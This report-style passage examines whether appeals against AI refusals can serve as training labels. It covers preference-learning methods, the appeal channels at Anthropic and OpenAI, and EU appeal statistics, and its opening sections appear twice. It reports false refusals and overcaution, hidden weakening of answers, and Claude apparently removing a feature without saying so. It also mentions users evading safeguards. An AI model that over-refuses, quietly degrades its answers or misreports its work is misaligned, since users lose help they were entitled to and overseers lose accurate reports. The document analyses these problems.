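# Using appeals against AI refusals as training data without rewarding pressure

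## Refusals, appeals and training labels

AI companies train chatbots and coding agents to turn down some requests, such as requests for help building weapons or breaking into other people's computers. A refusal is a response that withholds what the user asked for on safety or policy grounds, or a block by a separate filter that has the same effect. Some refusals are mistakes. A user who thinks so can sometimes appeal by asking the company to review that particular refusal, block or account ban. The company then upholds or overturns its decision. Developers can use the results for training, because each decided appeal is a judgment on a case where the system may have gone wrong, and language models learn how to behave from judgments.

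Suppose a user wants to remove the advertisements from their smart television and asks a coding model to help decompile the television's firmware, which means turning the device's built-in machine code back into something a programmer can read. The model refuses because the request resembles the early steps of a cyberattack. The user appeals, explains that they own the television, and wins. From this, the model could learn that decompiling firmware is fine, that it is fine for owners, that it is fine for people who say they are owners, or that refusals of this sort are reversed when users complain. The bare record of a granted appeal is consistent with all of these lessons, so it doesn't show which, if any, the model should learn.

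A real dispute in autumn 2026 came close to this. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a security researcher known as log4j used OpenAI's tools to analyse their own Samsung television and published the analysis on 21 October. Two days later OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "cyber abuse", and the researcher lost about $500 in credit. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote publicly that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that there was "no prohibition against reverse engineering" with Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI restored the account and apologised on 3 November. *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was also refusing users' requests for similar work.

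Neither Koebler nor 凤凰网 mentions a formal appeal, but there was plenty of public protest. OpenAI's apology email mentioned neither a rule change nor reverse engineering, so outsiders can't be certain whether OpenAI corrected a mistake in applying an unchanged rule or quietly gave in to pressure. Gogineni's statement, made about a week before access was restored, points to a mistake. Koebler suspects the AI companies of protecting other large corporations. Who is right matters a great deal to anyone who wants to train a model on the outcome, even if it hardly matters to a researcher whose account works again.

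### Two sources of refusal, two kinds of error

Sometimes the model writes the refusal, because its training made that the likely reply to such a request. Other times a safety classifier, a separate model that inspects requests or responses, flags the exchange as dangerous and stops it. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for programmers, explains how to distinguish the two. A refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier intervenes, the response breaks off and the programmer's software gets a stop code, usually with a policy category such as "cyber" and a one-line explanation. Anthropic warns that the same request will usually fail again on the same model, and recommends retrying it on a different Claude model. A block therefore reflects one model and its safeguards at one time, and not always the company's settled position on what the user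 may have.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that a safety filter blocked 2% of the requests. The models complied fully or partly with 21%, so most of the remaining responses were refusals in the models' own words. I would not assume the same split for coding agents.

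## Refusals, appeals and training labels

AI companies train chatbots and coding agents to turn down some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons or breaking into other people's computers. A refusal is a response that withholds what the user asked for on safety or policy grounds, or a block by a separate filter that has the same effect. Some refusals are mistakes. A user who thinks so can sometimes appeal by asking the company to review that particular refusal, block or account ban, and the company then upholds or overturns its decision. Developers can use the results as training data, because language models learn how to behave from judgments and each decided appeal is a judgment on a case where the system may have gone wrong.

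Suppose a user wants to remove the advertisements from their smart television and asks a coding model to help decompile its firmware, that is, to turn the machine code built into the device back into something a programmer can read. The model refuses because the request resembles the early steps of a cyberattack. The user appeals, explains that they own the television, and wins. The record of the granted appeal alone doesn't show what the model should learn, if anything. The lesson could be that decompiling firmware is fine for anyone, for owners, or for people who say they are owners. The model could also learn that complaining is enough to overturn this kind of refusal.

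In a similar real dispute, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j on 23 October 2026 for "cyber abuse", according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The researcher lost about $500 in credit with the account. Two days before the closure, they had published an analysis of their own Samsung television, done with OpenAI's tools. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote publicly that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that there was "no prohibition against reverse engineering" with Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI restored the account and apologised on 3 November. Koebler (2026) reported in *Reverse Engineer Anything* that users of Anthropic's Claude were also getting refusals for similar work.

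Neither Koebler nor 凤凰网 mentions a formal appeal, but there was plenty of public protest. OpenAI apologized by email without mentioning a rule change or reverse engineering, so an outsider can't be certain whether it corrected a mistake under an existing rule or quietly gave in. Gogineni's statement, about a week before the restoration, points to a mistake, while Koebler suspects the AI companies of protecting other large corporations. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to train a model on the outcome, even if it hardly matters to a researcher whose account works again.

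### Two sources of refusal

Sometimes the model writes the refusal, because its training made that the likely reply to such a request. At other times a safety classifier, a separate model that inspects requests or responses, judges the exchange dangerous and stops it. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier intervenes, the response breaks off and the programmer's software receives a stop code, with details such as a policy category ("cyber", for example) and a one-line explanation. Anthropic warns that the same request will usually fail again on the same model, and recommends retrying it on a different Claude model. A block therefore reflects one model and its safeguards at one time, and does not always reflect the company's settled view of what the user may have.

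Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. A safety filter blocked the request in 2% of cases and the models complied fully or partly in 21%, so most of the remaining cases were refusals by the models themselves. The proportion of refusals that come from filters may be different for coding agents. 凤凰网 describes Claude Code sessions that broke off partway through a reverse-engineering task, which is how a classifier block would look to the user.

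The source of a refusal determines what training can fix. If a classifier stopped the television request, the model may have been partway through a good answer, and retraining it won't help. Adjusting the classifier won't help if the model itself still declines. A company can also leave both unchanged and change how it treats the user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, reduces blocking for security professionals who pass a check, though Anthropic cautions that they may still meet "model refusals and classifier blocks" in work it allows.

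### Two errors

A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the rules, correctly applied, allow. Harmful compliance is the opposite error, in which the model helps with something the rules forbid. A developer can eliminate false refusals by making the model refuse nothing, or harmful compliance by making it refuse everything, so a figure for one means little without the other. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety training, reports how often a model complies on two sets of harmful prompts, where a low number is good, and on two sets of prompts that only look harmful, where a high number is good. It also counts a reply as a refusal if it sounds helpful but leaves out the core of what the user wanted. By that definition, a television owner who gets three paragraphs on warranty law and no help with the code has been refused, but may never think to appeal.

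Whether a refusal is false depends on whose rules apply and when. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and found refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9%. Although encyclopaedia text is generally innocuous, some of those refusals may have been correct by the developer's own rules. The Chinese model DeepSeek often refused topics that China censors, and Chinese law regulates what AI companies' models may generate. Someone reviewing an appeal usually has to apply the rule, even if it is a bad one. Rules also change without notice. Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text rise substantially in August 2025 with no announcement from OpenAI, and a reviewer's decision from before such a shift may be a poor guide to the right answer after it.

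### How a judgment becomes behaviour

Developers label each training example with a judgment of which behaviour was right. In preference learning, the label marks one response as better than another, or a single response as good or bad. Developers have three common ways to train a model on these labels.

The oldest of them starts with a reward model, which is a model that scores responses. People compare two responses to the same request and pick one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook treatment, derives the standard reward model from the Bradley–Terry formula, which links those choices to scores:

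$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the response the judge picked (the winner) and $y_l$ is the one the judge rejected (the loser). The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and the bar before $x$ means "given this request". $P$ is the probability that a judge picks $y_w$ over $y_l$, and $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to request $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$, here the gap between the two scores, into a probability, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for $y_w$ gives about 88%.

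The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The language model then writes responses, and training shifts it towards those the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Fitting the reward model uses only the difference between two responses' scores. If a reviewer prefers help to refusal for the television request, the reward model is therefore trained to score help higher, but not to judge whether either response was acceptable.

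Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. For any set of scores, a formula gives the language model that would do best on them under the drift penalty. Rearranged, the formula gives a response's score from how much likelier the trained model is to write it than a frozen reference copy is. The score also includes a term that is hard to compute, but this term depends only on the request, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry compares the two responses. Training then raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how well a model trained this way generalises to unfamiliar requests, compared with one trained through an explicit reward.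 This gap is important for appeals because a model that learns from a case about one television should then handle other devices properly.

A reviewer who overturns a refusal marks one response as bad but may never write a good one, so appeals don't naturally produce pairs of good and bad responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) presents a method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that learns from single responses marked good or bad. It compares each response's implied score with a reference point, which rises as the model drifts from a frozen copy of itself. If the model makes a good response more likely by changing everything at once, the reference point rises too and the model gains nothing. In principle, this should discourage the model from fixing false refusals by refusing less of everything. However, the evidence for KTO comes mostly from mathematics, reasoning, coding and general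 chat, where it matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

Two other properties of KTO matter for appeals. It weights good and bad marks separately, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad marks more weight where avoiding harm matters most. It also learns almost nothing from examples whose implied scores have become extreme. They say this partly protects against wrong labels, though it can also discard hard but necessary examples. KTO might therefore discard a correct overturn that conflicts with hundreds of older examples, along with the wrong labels.

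In their standard form, none of these methods records why the judge preferred a response. The label is the same whether a reviewer granted the television appeal because the rule allows decompiling, because the user sent a receipt, or because the user wrote eleven times.

### Remedy, measurement and label

An appeal can produce a remedy for the person who filed it, a measurement of the system, and a label for training. Each needs different evidence, though people tend to treat them as one thing.

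A remedy gives the television owner an answer, or restores log4j's account and $500 in credit. To decide on one, the reviewer needs facts about this person and this request, which can include things the model never saw, such as proof of purchase. The company may also grant a remedy out of goodwill, without deciding that anyone made a mistake. If the reviewer gets it wrong, the direct damage is mostly limited to what one user does with the help.

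Measuring how often the system errs requires a sample of refusals drawn without regard to who complained, and another sample of requests that the model answered. The error rate can't be estimated from one case or from a set of cases that users picked. Dai and colleagues came closer to this kind of measurement by running the same texts through the same systems at regular intervals, without any appellants.

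A training label applies to everyone who might send the same words, so a refusal should be labeled wrong only if a reviewer finds that it was wrong under the rule in force, given the evidence the model had. An overturn that meets this test is a merits overturn. If the reviewer in the television case overturned the refusal because of the receipt, the overturn was right, but the original refusal may have been right too, and labeling it wrong would teach the model to trust people who have no receipt. If the rule lets anyone decompile a device of this kind, the receipt was irrelevant and the label is correct.

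OpenAI's response to log4j included a remedy, a claim about the whole system, and a statement of the rule. The remedy was an email that restored one account. Gogineni gave no count to support the claim, "mostly accidental". The rule, "no prohibition against reverse engineering", is the most important information for a label, but stating it does not show that log4j's own requests fell within it.

### What is wrong with appeals as training data

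Users who appeal are a self-selected group who know that they can appeal, have the time to do it and think they can win. Many users with a legitimate complaint leave without appealing. For example, Koebler found people who reverse-engineer their devices moving to models that they can run on their own machines.

People who appeal also want the same outcome, which is to have the refusal reversed. Hardly anyone appeals because a model was too helpful, so appeals contain evidence of false refusals and almost none of harmful compliance. If a developer trains only on granted appeals, every example shows the model that refusing was a mistake. Upheld refusals, if the developer keeps them, show when refusing was right, but they too cover only requests that the system initially refused. The Bradley–Terry model treats people's choices as noisy readings of an underlying strength. Random noise averages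 out as the data grow, but a consistent bias does not, so more biased data makes the model more confident of the wrong answer.

Appellants can also learn what works. If claims of ownership win appeals, people will start making false ones, and the users whom Koebler describes were already comparing notes on Reddit and Discord about what Claude would refuse. A model usually can't check such a claim, yet the claim can change its behaviour a lot. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models by putting a sentence such as "I'm a defense lawyer" in front of harmless requests. Refusals rose by a factor of 2 to 20, though they barely changed in one of the four. On English text from real Swiss court judgments, adding a sentence that said the request came from a supreme court's legal counsel raised one model's refusal rate from 18.8%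 to 69.0%. The claims backfired in those models, but training on appeals that people won with such claims could easily make the claims reduce refusals instead.

The problem is to use decided appeals to reduce false refusals without increasing harmful compliance, even when people filing appeals know that the model learns from their appeals.

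## How users can contest an AI refusal today

Developers can learn from the outcomes of appeals only if someone rules on them. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both invite users to report mistaken refusals, but neither commits on its help pages to ruling on those reports. The decisions they do describe are about people, namely whether to give an applicant wider access or restore a banned user's account. Much of what users file about particular refusals is therefore a complaint without a ruling.

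### Ratings and reports of mistaken blocks

The thumbs-down button under a ChatGPT message is probably the easiest channel to find. OpenAI's help page on reporting content tells users to press it and pick "Safety or Legal concern" if a message may break the company's terms or the law. The page has no instructions for users who find the model too cautious. OpenAI's form for examples "where our models did not meet your expectations" suits that complaint better. Anyone who fills it in agrees that OpenAI may use the submission for training and evaluations. OpenAI doesn't say whether it replies or who reads the form.

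Anthropic has a way for users to report false refusals, at least on its Claude Fable models. On the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it asks users to press "Send feedback" if a blocked request seems unrelated to the topics its classifiers cover, or if legitimate work keeps getting blocked. It doesn't ask for evidence or promise a reply. Anthropic says the reports help it "narrow and improve these safeguards", which suggests that it uses them to adjust the classifiers and not to train Claude itself.

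Users may not have much evidence to give when they contest a block, because they may not know what caused it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so something the user never typed can trigger a block.

OpenAI asks for more detail from security professionals it has already approved for sensitive work. If a safeguard blocks a clearly defensive request, it asks them to send Support the exact message, the model and product, the time, the request ID if they have one, and a short redacted description of the task. An engineer could probably use these details to find the block in the company's logs, but may not be able to judge whether the block was right, since the redacted parts could be the ones that matter.

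Most users presumably just try again after a refusal. Anthropic tells blocked users that they can edit their message and retry, and that editing often helps. This is sensible advice, but it leaves an ambiguous record, because a user whose retry succeeds may have clarified an innocent request or disguised a harmful one.

### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved organisations could use, but with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's outputs. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. This is still a partial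 refusal, because the user got an answer from a weaker model than the one they asked for, though Anthropic called it "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

Anthropic said that the classifiers would catch harmless requests. It sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, partly because Mythos 5 had done well at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. That skill could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom don't work in security or biology.

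Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collects complaints from security researchers who check the code behind cryptocurrency systems for weaknesses. Joseph Delong, the chief executive of Colossus Pay, wrote that Fable 5 "outright refuses to do a smart contract audit". The developer Banteg claimed that the safeguards blocked every security-related prompt.

Many of these blocks were probably intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks ambiguous security requests, such as requests to find vulnerabilities. As a safety margin, it also blocks some requests it considers likely benign. An auditor who objects to this is mostly objecting to the rule, which a reviewer would have to apply.

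Anthropic's help page still advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development, although *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The safeguards on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, also flagged work in computational structural biology and teaching materials on cybersecurity, according to SC Media. In April 2026 alone, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, filed more than 30 reports of such blocks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track bugs.

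All of these users at least knew that something had stopped them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes another set of safeguards, under which Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers, without notice, to requests about "frontier LLM development". This category covers work such as building the infrastructure to train large language models. Anthropic disclosed these safeguards in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety testing. The company estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

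*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the methods from the system card. Anthropic could modify the prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour), or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes behaviour by training only a small number of weights. An affected user got a bad answer and couldn't tell it from an ordinary failure. Users can't appeal a refusal they don't know about, so a low number of complaints would have been very weak evidence of how often these safeguards were wrong.

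Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote of "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected instead that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. Making the safeguards visible would not address that objection.

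Anthropic agreed to disclose when it applied the restriction, but kept the restriction in place. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman on 10 June, the day after the launch. The company told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that programmers using the model through its API would get a reason for each one. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these models closely, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

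Willison also quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard by trying variants of a request until one gets through, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It therefore expected visible safeguards to block more requests by mistake, and warned in a statement Goldman quotes that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Neither Goldman nor Willison quotes an estimate of the increase.

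I think this reasoning was better than the reaction to it suggests, although Anthropic was right to reverse the decision. The notice that lets a wronged user object also shows an attacker where the boundary is, and this applies to any appeal system that explains its decisions. But with secrecy, the people affected can't report mistakes, and the company loses the evidence it needs to check its claim of very few false positives.

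On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Complaints from mid-June and July could therefore be about the same request but different classifiers.

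Users of Fable 5 and 5.1 see a notice when the model switches, and a label naming the model that answered. They can switch back, or turn off automatic switching so that a block pauses the conversation. They can also send the feedback described above. If a classifier stops a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development, but not in other categories. It says that the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that its false positive rates are lowest in these three areas, but it doesn't give the rates. Its help page mentions no refund for mistaken blocks.

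Suspicion of hidden limits returned in November, when Pietro Schirano, a developer, complained that Claude models "try to sabotage" machine-learning research. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning when the model responds. Arbus added that during training, Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Such a limit is harder to contest than the hidden safeguards were, because it produces no block or notice and there is no particular decision for a reviewer to reverse.

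Arbus attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made for itself during a long task. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, published what looked like an example, in which Claude apparently agreed to add a racial-preference feature and then removed it without reporting the removal. If Kozloski's account is accurate, the user could discover this refusal only by checking the work. Arbus advised asking Claude to review and remove its own rules, which makes the model the first reviewer of its own refusal.

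### Applying for wider access

A security professional who is repeatedly blocked can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for an exemption from some of the blocks. The program had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three, covering recent Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
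| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

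The evidence requirements get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm must also show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with recognised certificates, and has recently worked for a client. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government review every application for Specialized Access together.

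Applicants get an email with a decision or a request for more information. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. Some requests are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious purpose.

OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access, in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to patch a system or from someone who wants to break into it. Since the wording can be identical, the company has to look at who is asking. Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security testing.

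OpenAI reviews each request for access based on the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion doesn't show whether an earlier refusal was correct, though it may be a reasonable way to ration a powerful tool. Even after approval, refusals stay at their usual level until an administrator or the user turns on reduced refusals.

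Approval also doesn't cover every model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red, which individuals can't apply for. So an independent researcher who passes OpenAI's checks can still get the standard refusals on that model.

Both programmes therefore give users a remedy but don't produce a training label. Approval changes how the system treats one account, based on evidence the model never saw, as with the television owner's receipt.

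### Declined applications and closed accounts

In July 2026 Anthropic offered something close to an appeal to both applicants and approved users. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, it wrote, "We expect to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly." It asked users first to check that they were signed in to the right organisation and that their work wasn't of a kind it always prohibits, such as writing ransomware. If something still seemed wrong, they could submit a report or appeal form. Anthropic said the feedback would help refine the safeguards, but it didn't say who would decide the outcome or how soon.

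As of early December, the programme's page doesn't mention that form, though it may still exist. Anthropic now tells declined applicants that they can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Reapplying may well be faster for the applicant, but it is less informative for anyone studying the decisions, because a successful second application doesn't show whether the first decision was a mistake.

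The general reasons Anthropic lists for turning an organisation down include a business outside defensive security, an identity Anthropic couldn't confirm, the organisation's legal environment, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Several of these are unrelated to the blocked request.

Some users lost their Daybreak access because of a mistake by OpenAI. The company apologised and told those it had emailed to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. One of them wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that they had held Daybreak Blue for more than a month before losing it through the mistake. They reapplied as instructed and got a message saying that they were ineligible or that their identity couldn't be verified. Support then told them that it could neither restore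 the old result nor change the new one.

Another applicant reports a similar problem in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. They passed the identity check, but OpenAI declined them and told them to contact Support if this was a mistake. Support said it could not escalate the case or find out what was wrong. In both accounts, the applicants could only contact people who had no power to overturn the decision. These are two users' own accounts, so they can't show how common the problem is.

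OpenAI has a clearer procedure for bans. Its *Transparency & content moderation* page lists "enforcement actions", which include warnings, limits on sharing, and restricting or closing an account. OpenAI may notify the user and give its reasons. The user can appeal by email or through Support, and OpenAI may reassess the case using any new information. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the action. It may also act against people who misuse the process, for example by filing manifestly unfounded complaints. This procedure would have covered the closure of log4j's account in October, but the listed actions don't include a single refusal.

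None of these Anthropic and OpenAI pages gives outcomes for complaints about single refusals, though some companies publish totals for bans and ban appeals. This section does not examine whether any company publishes outcomes for single refusals elsewhere. It also does not examine Anthropic's procedure for appealing bans, the channels at other AI companies, or biologists' first-hand complaints about Fable 5.

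The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to handle complaints from users whose posts they remove or whose accounts they suspend. We also haven't checked whether this duty applies to any chatbot, and it isn't clear that refusing to write something would count as a decision the duty covers.

### The reverse-engineering blocks of autumn 2026

Anthropic also had a dispute while OpenAI was dealing with log4j. Around 27 October, a user known as Chasm noticed a new instruction that Anthropic's servers were sending to Claude Code. It told Claude to build original games, games in a genre and games from the user's own designs, but not "a recreation of a specific existing game" (Parreno, 2026, *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*). Users had no setting to turn the rule off.

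*Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt on the Opus 5.5 model, because using Claude to infringe intellectual property breaks its usage policy. Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the rule on 30 October. He invited developers to "send it my way" if Claude turned down a project that was theirs. The appeal route for a new rule affecting a widely used product was therefore a message to one employee on social media. Osmani didn't say what would count as proof that a game was the developer's own.

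Other users complained about blocks that had no obvious connection to games. On 31 October, *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* (Tom's Hardware) relayed claims that Claude was stopping harmless reverse engineering, including work with a popular tool called Reverse Engineer Anything. Blake (2026), in *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games*, adds the examples of analysing Windows crash files and removing unwanted software from smart televisions. Anthropic had not confirmed that the game rule caused any of these blocks. In the summary, Blake nevertheless writes that Osmani confirmed the rule had blocked security research, a stronger claim than any in the post that Leong quotes.

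A cyber classifier seems the more likely explanation for at least some of these cases, because a crash file isn't a game and the sessions that 凤凰网 describes broke off partway through. Rewriting the two sentences in the prompt would not affect a block by a classifier.

By 2 November, Tom's Hardware had direct reports of blocked reverse engineering, which it described in *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. Three days later, it reported a change to the game rule in *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*. Claude would now offer to build an original game in the same genre when a user asked for a copy. Osmani acknowledged that Claude Code had pushed back on projects "it should have just built".

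Game developers complained in public and got an admission of error and a new rule within about ten days of the first sighting. The admission doesn't identify the projects that Claude wrongly refused. Before using any of those refusals as training labels, Anthropic would have to check whether each involved an original game or a clone, and judge it by the rule that applied at the time.

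## What appeal records can and cannot measure

Anthropic and OpenAI don't report outcomes on the pages where they invite complaints about refusals, so the nearest large body of evidence comes from content moderation. Every six months, social networks and online shops in the European Union decide tens of millions of complaints about posts, product listings and accounts, and EU law requires them to publish totals. A developer can't calculate an error rate from such totals, but under strict conditions the number of overturned decisions can establish a minimum number of mistakes that a system made.

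### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to run an internal complaint system, in which they review their own decisions. Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent settlement body. The body's ruling doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith.

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission gives no total for unappealed decisions, so its figures can't show how often the platforms were wrong. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their decisions to enforce their own terms, not because content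 was illegal. In that respect, the decisions resemble an AI company's refusals under its usage policy.

Platforms first had to use a common template in their reports on July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the template as a way to compare platforms. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, used these reports to add up complaints to the largest platforms. The platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of them (39.1%). The percentage excludes Google Search because it reported 17.8 million complaints without their outcomes.

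YouTube reversed 9.6% of the complaints it decided, Snapchat 11.8%, TikTok 46.2%, Amazon 67.1% and the online retailer SHEIN 93.5%. Maynard thinks the marketplaces restore many contested products after reviewing them again. If SHEIN's sellers often win by sending a missing safety certificate or correcting a listing, many of the original removals may have been right.

Few disputes reach an outside body. Settlement bodies decided 7,770 in the same six months, and 85.5% of the rulings went against the platform. Maynard leaves open whether this is because only the strongest cases get that far or because platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. Platforms often don't send the evidence, which probably explains much of the 85.5%.

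### Rulings without evidence

Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks the decision against the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026 and lists 10,285 decisions. Users won 7,378 of them by default because the platform didn't send the content. The Centre's staff reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 and upholding it in 1,193. Platforms lost 88% of all rulings, but only 59% of those in which staff reviewed the content. Default rulings aren't evidence about whether a post broke the rules, so a company that used them as training labels would be training its model on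 platforms' failure to send content.

The 59% is an average over very different disputes. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 35% of the account suspensions it could examine, 52% of the removals, and 63% of the cases where the platform had left reported content up. It examined more than 2,100 cases of content left up and fewer than 150 suspensions, so the average mostly reflects complaints that platforms did too little. Users had submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the platforms rarely supplied the posts behind them. The Commission also gives a figure for settlement bodies, 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but doesn't separate default rulings from the rest.

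Overturn rates also depend on who complains. The Slovak association digiQ won 84% of its disputes in which the Centre read the content. After a Champions League football match in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech filed hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them and sided with Vigilia Tech in all 20. These groups presumably picked clear cases, which would raise any platform's overturn rate regardless of how much hate speech the platform misses.

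### Anthropic's bans

The closest equivalent from an AI company is Anthropic's count of account bans. From July to December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The table also covers the two previous half-years and the following one, and includes two ratios calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
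|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

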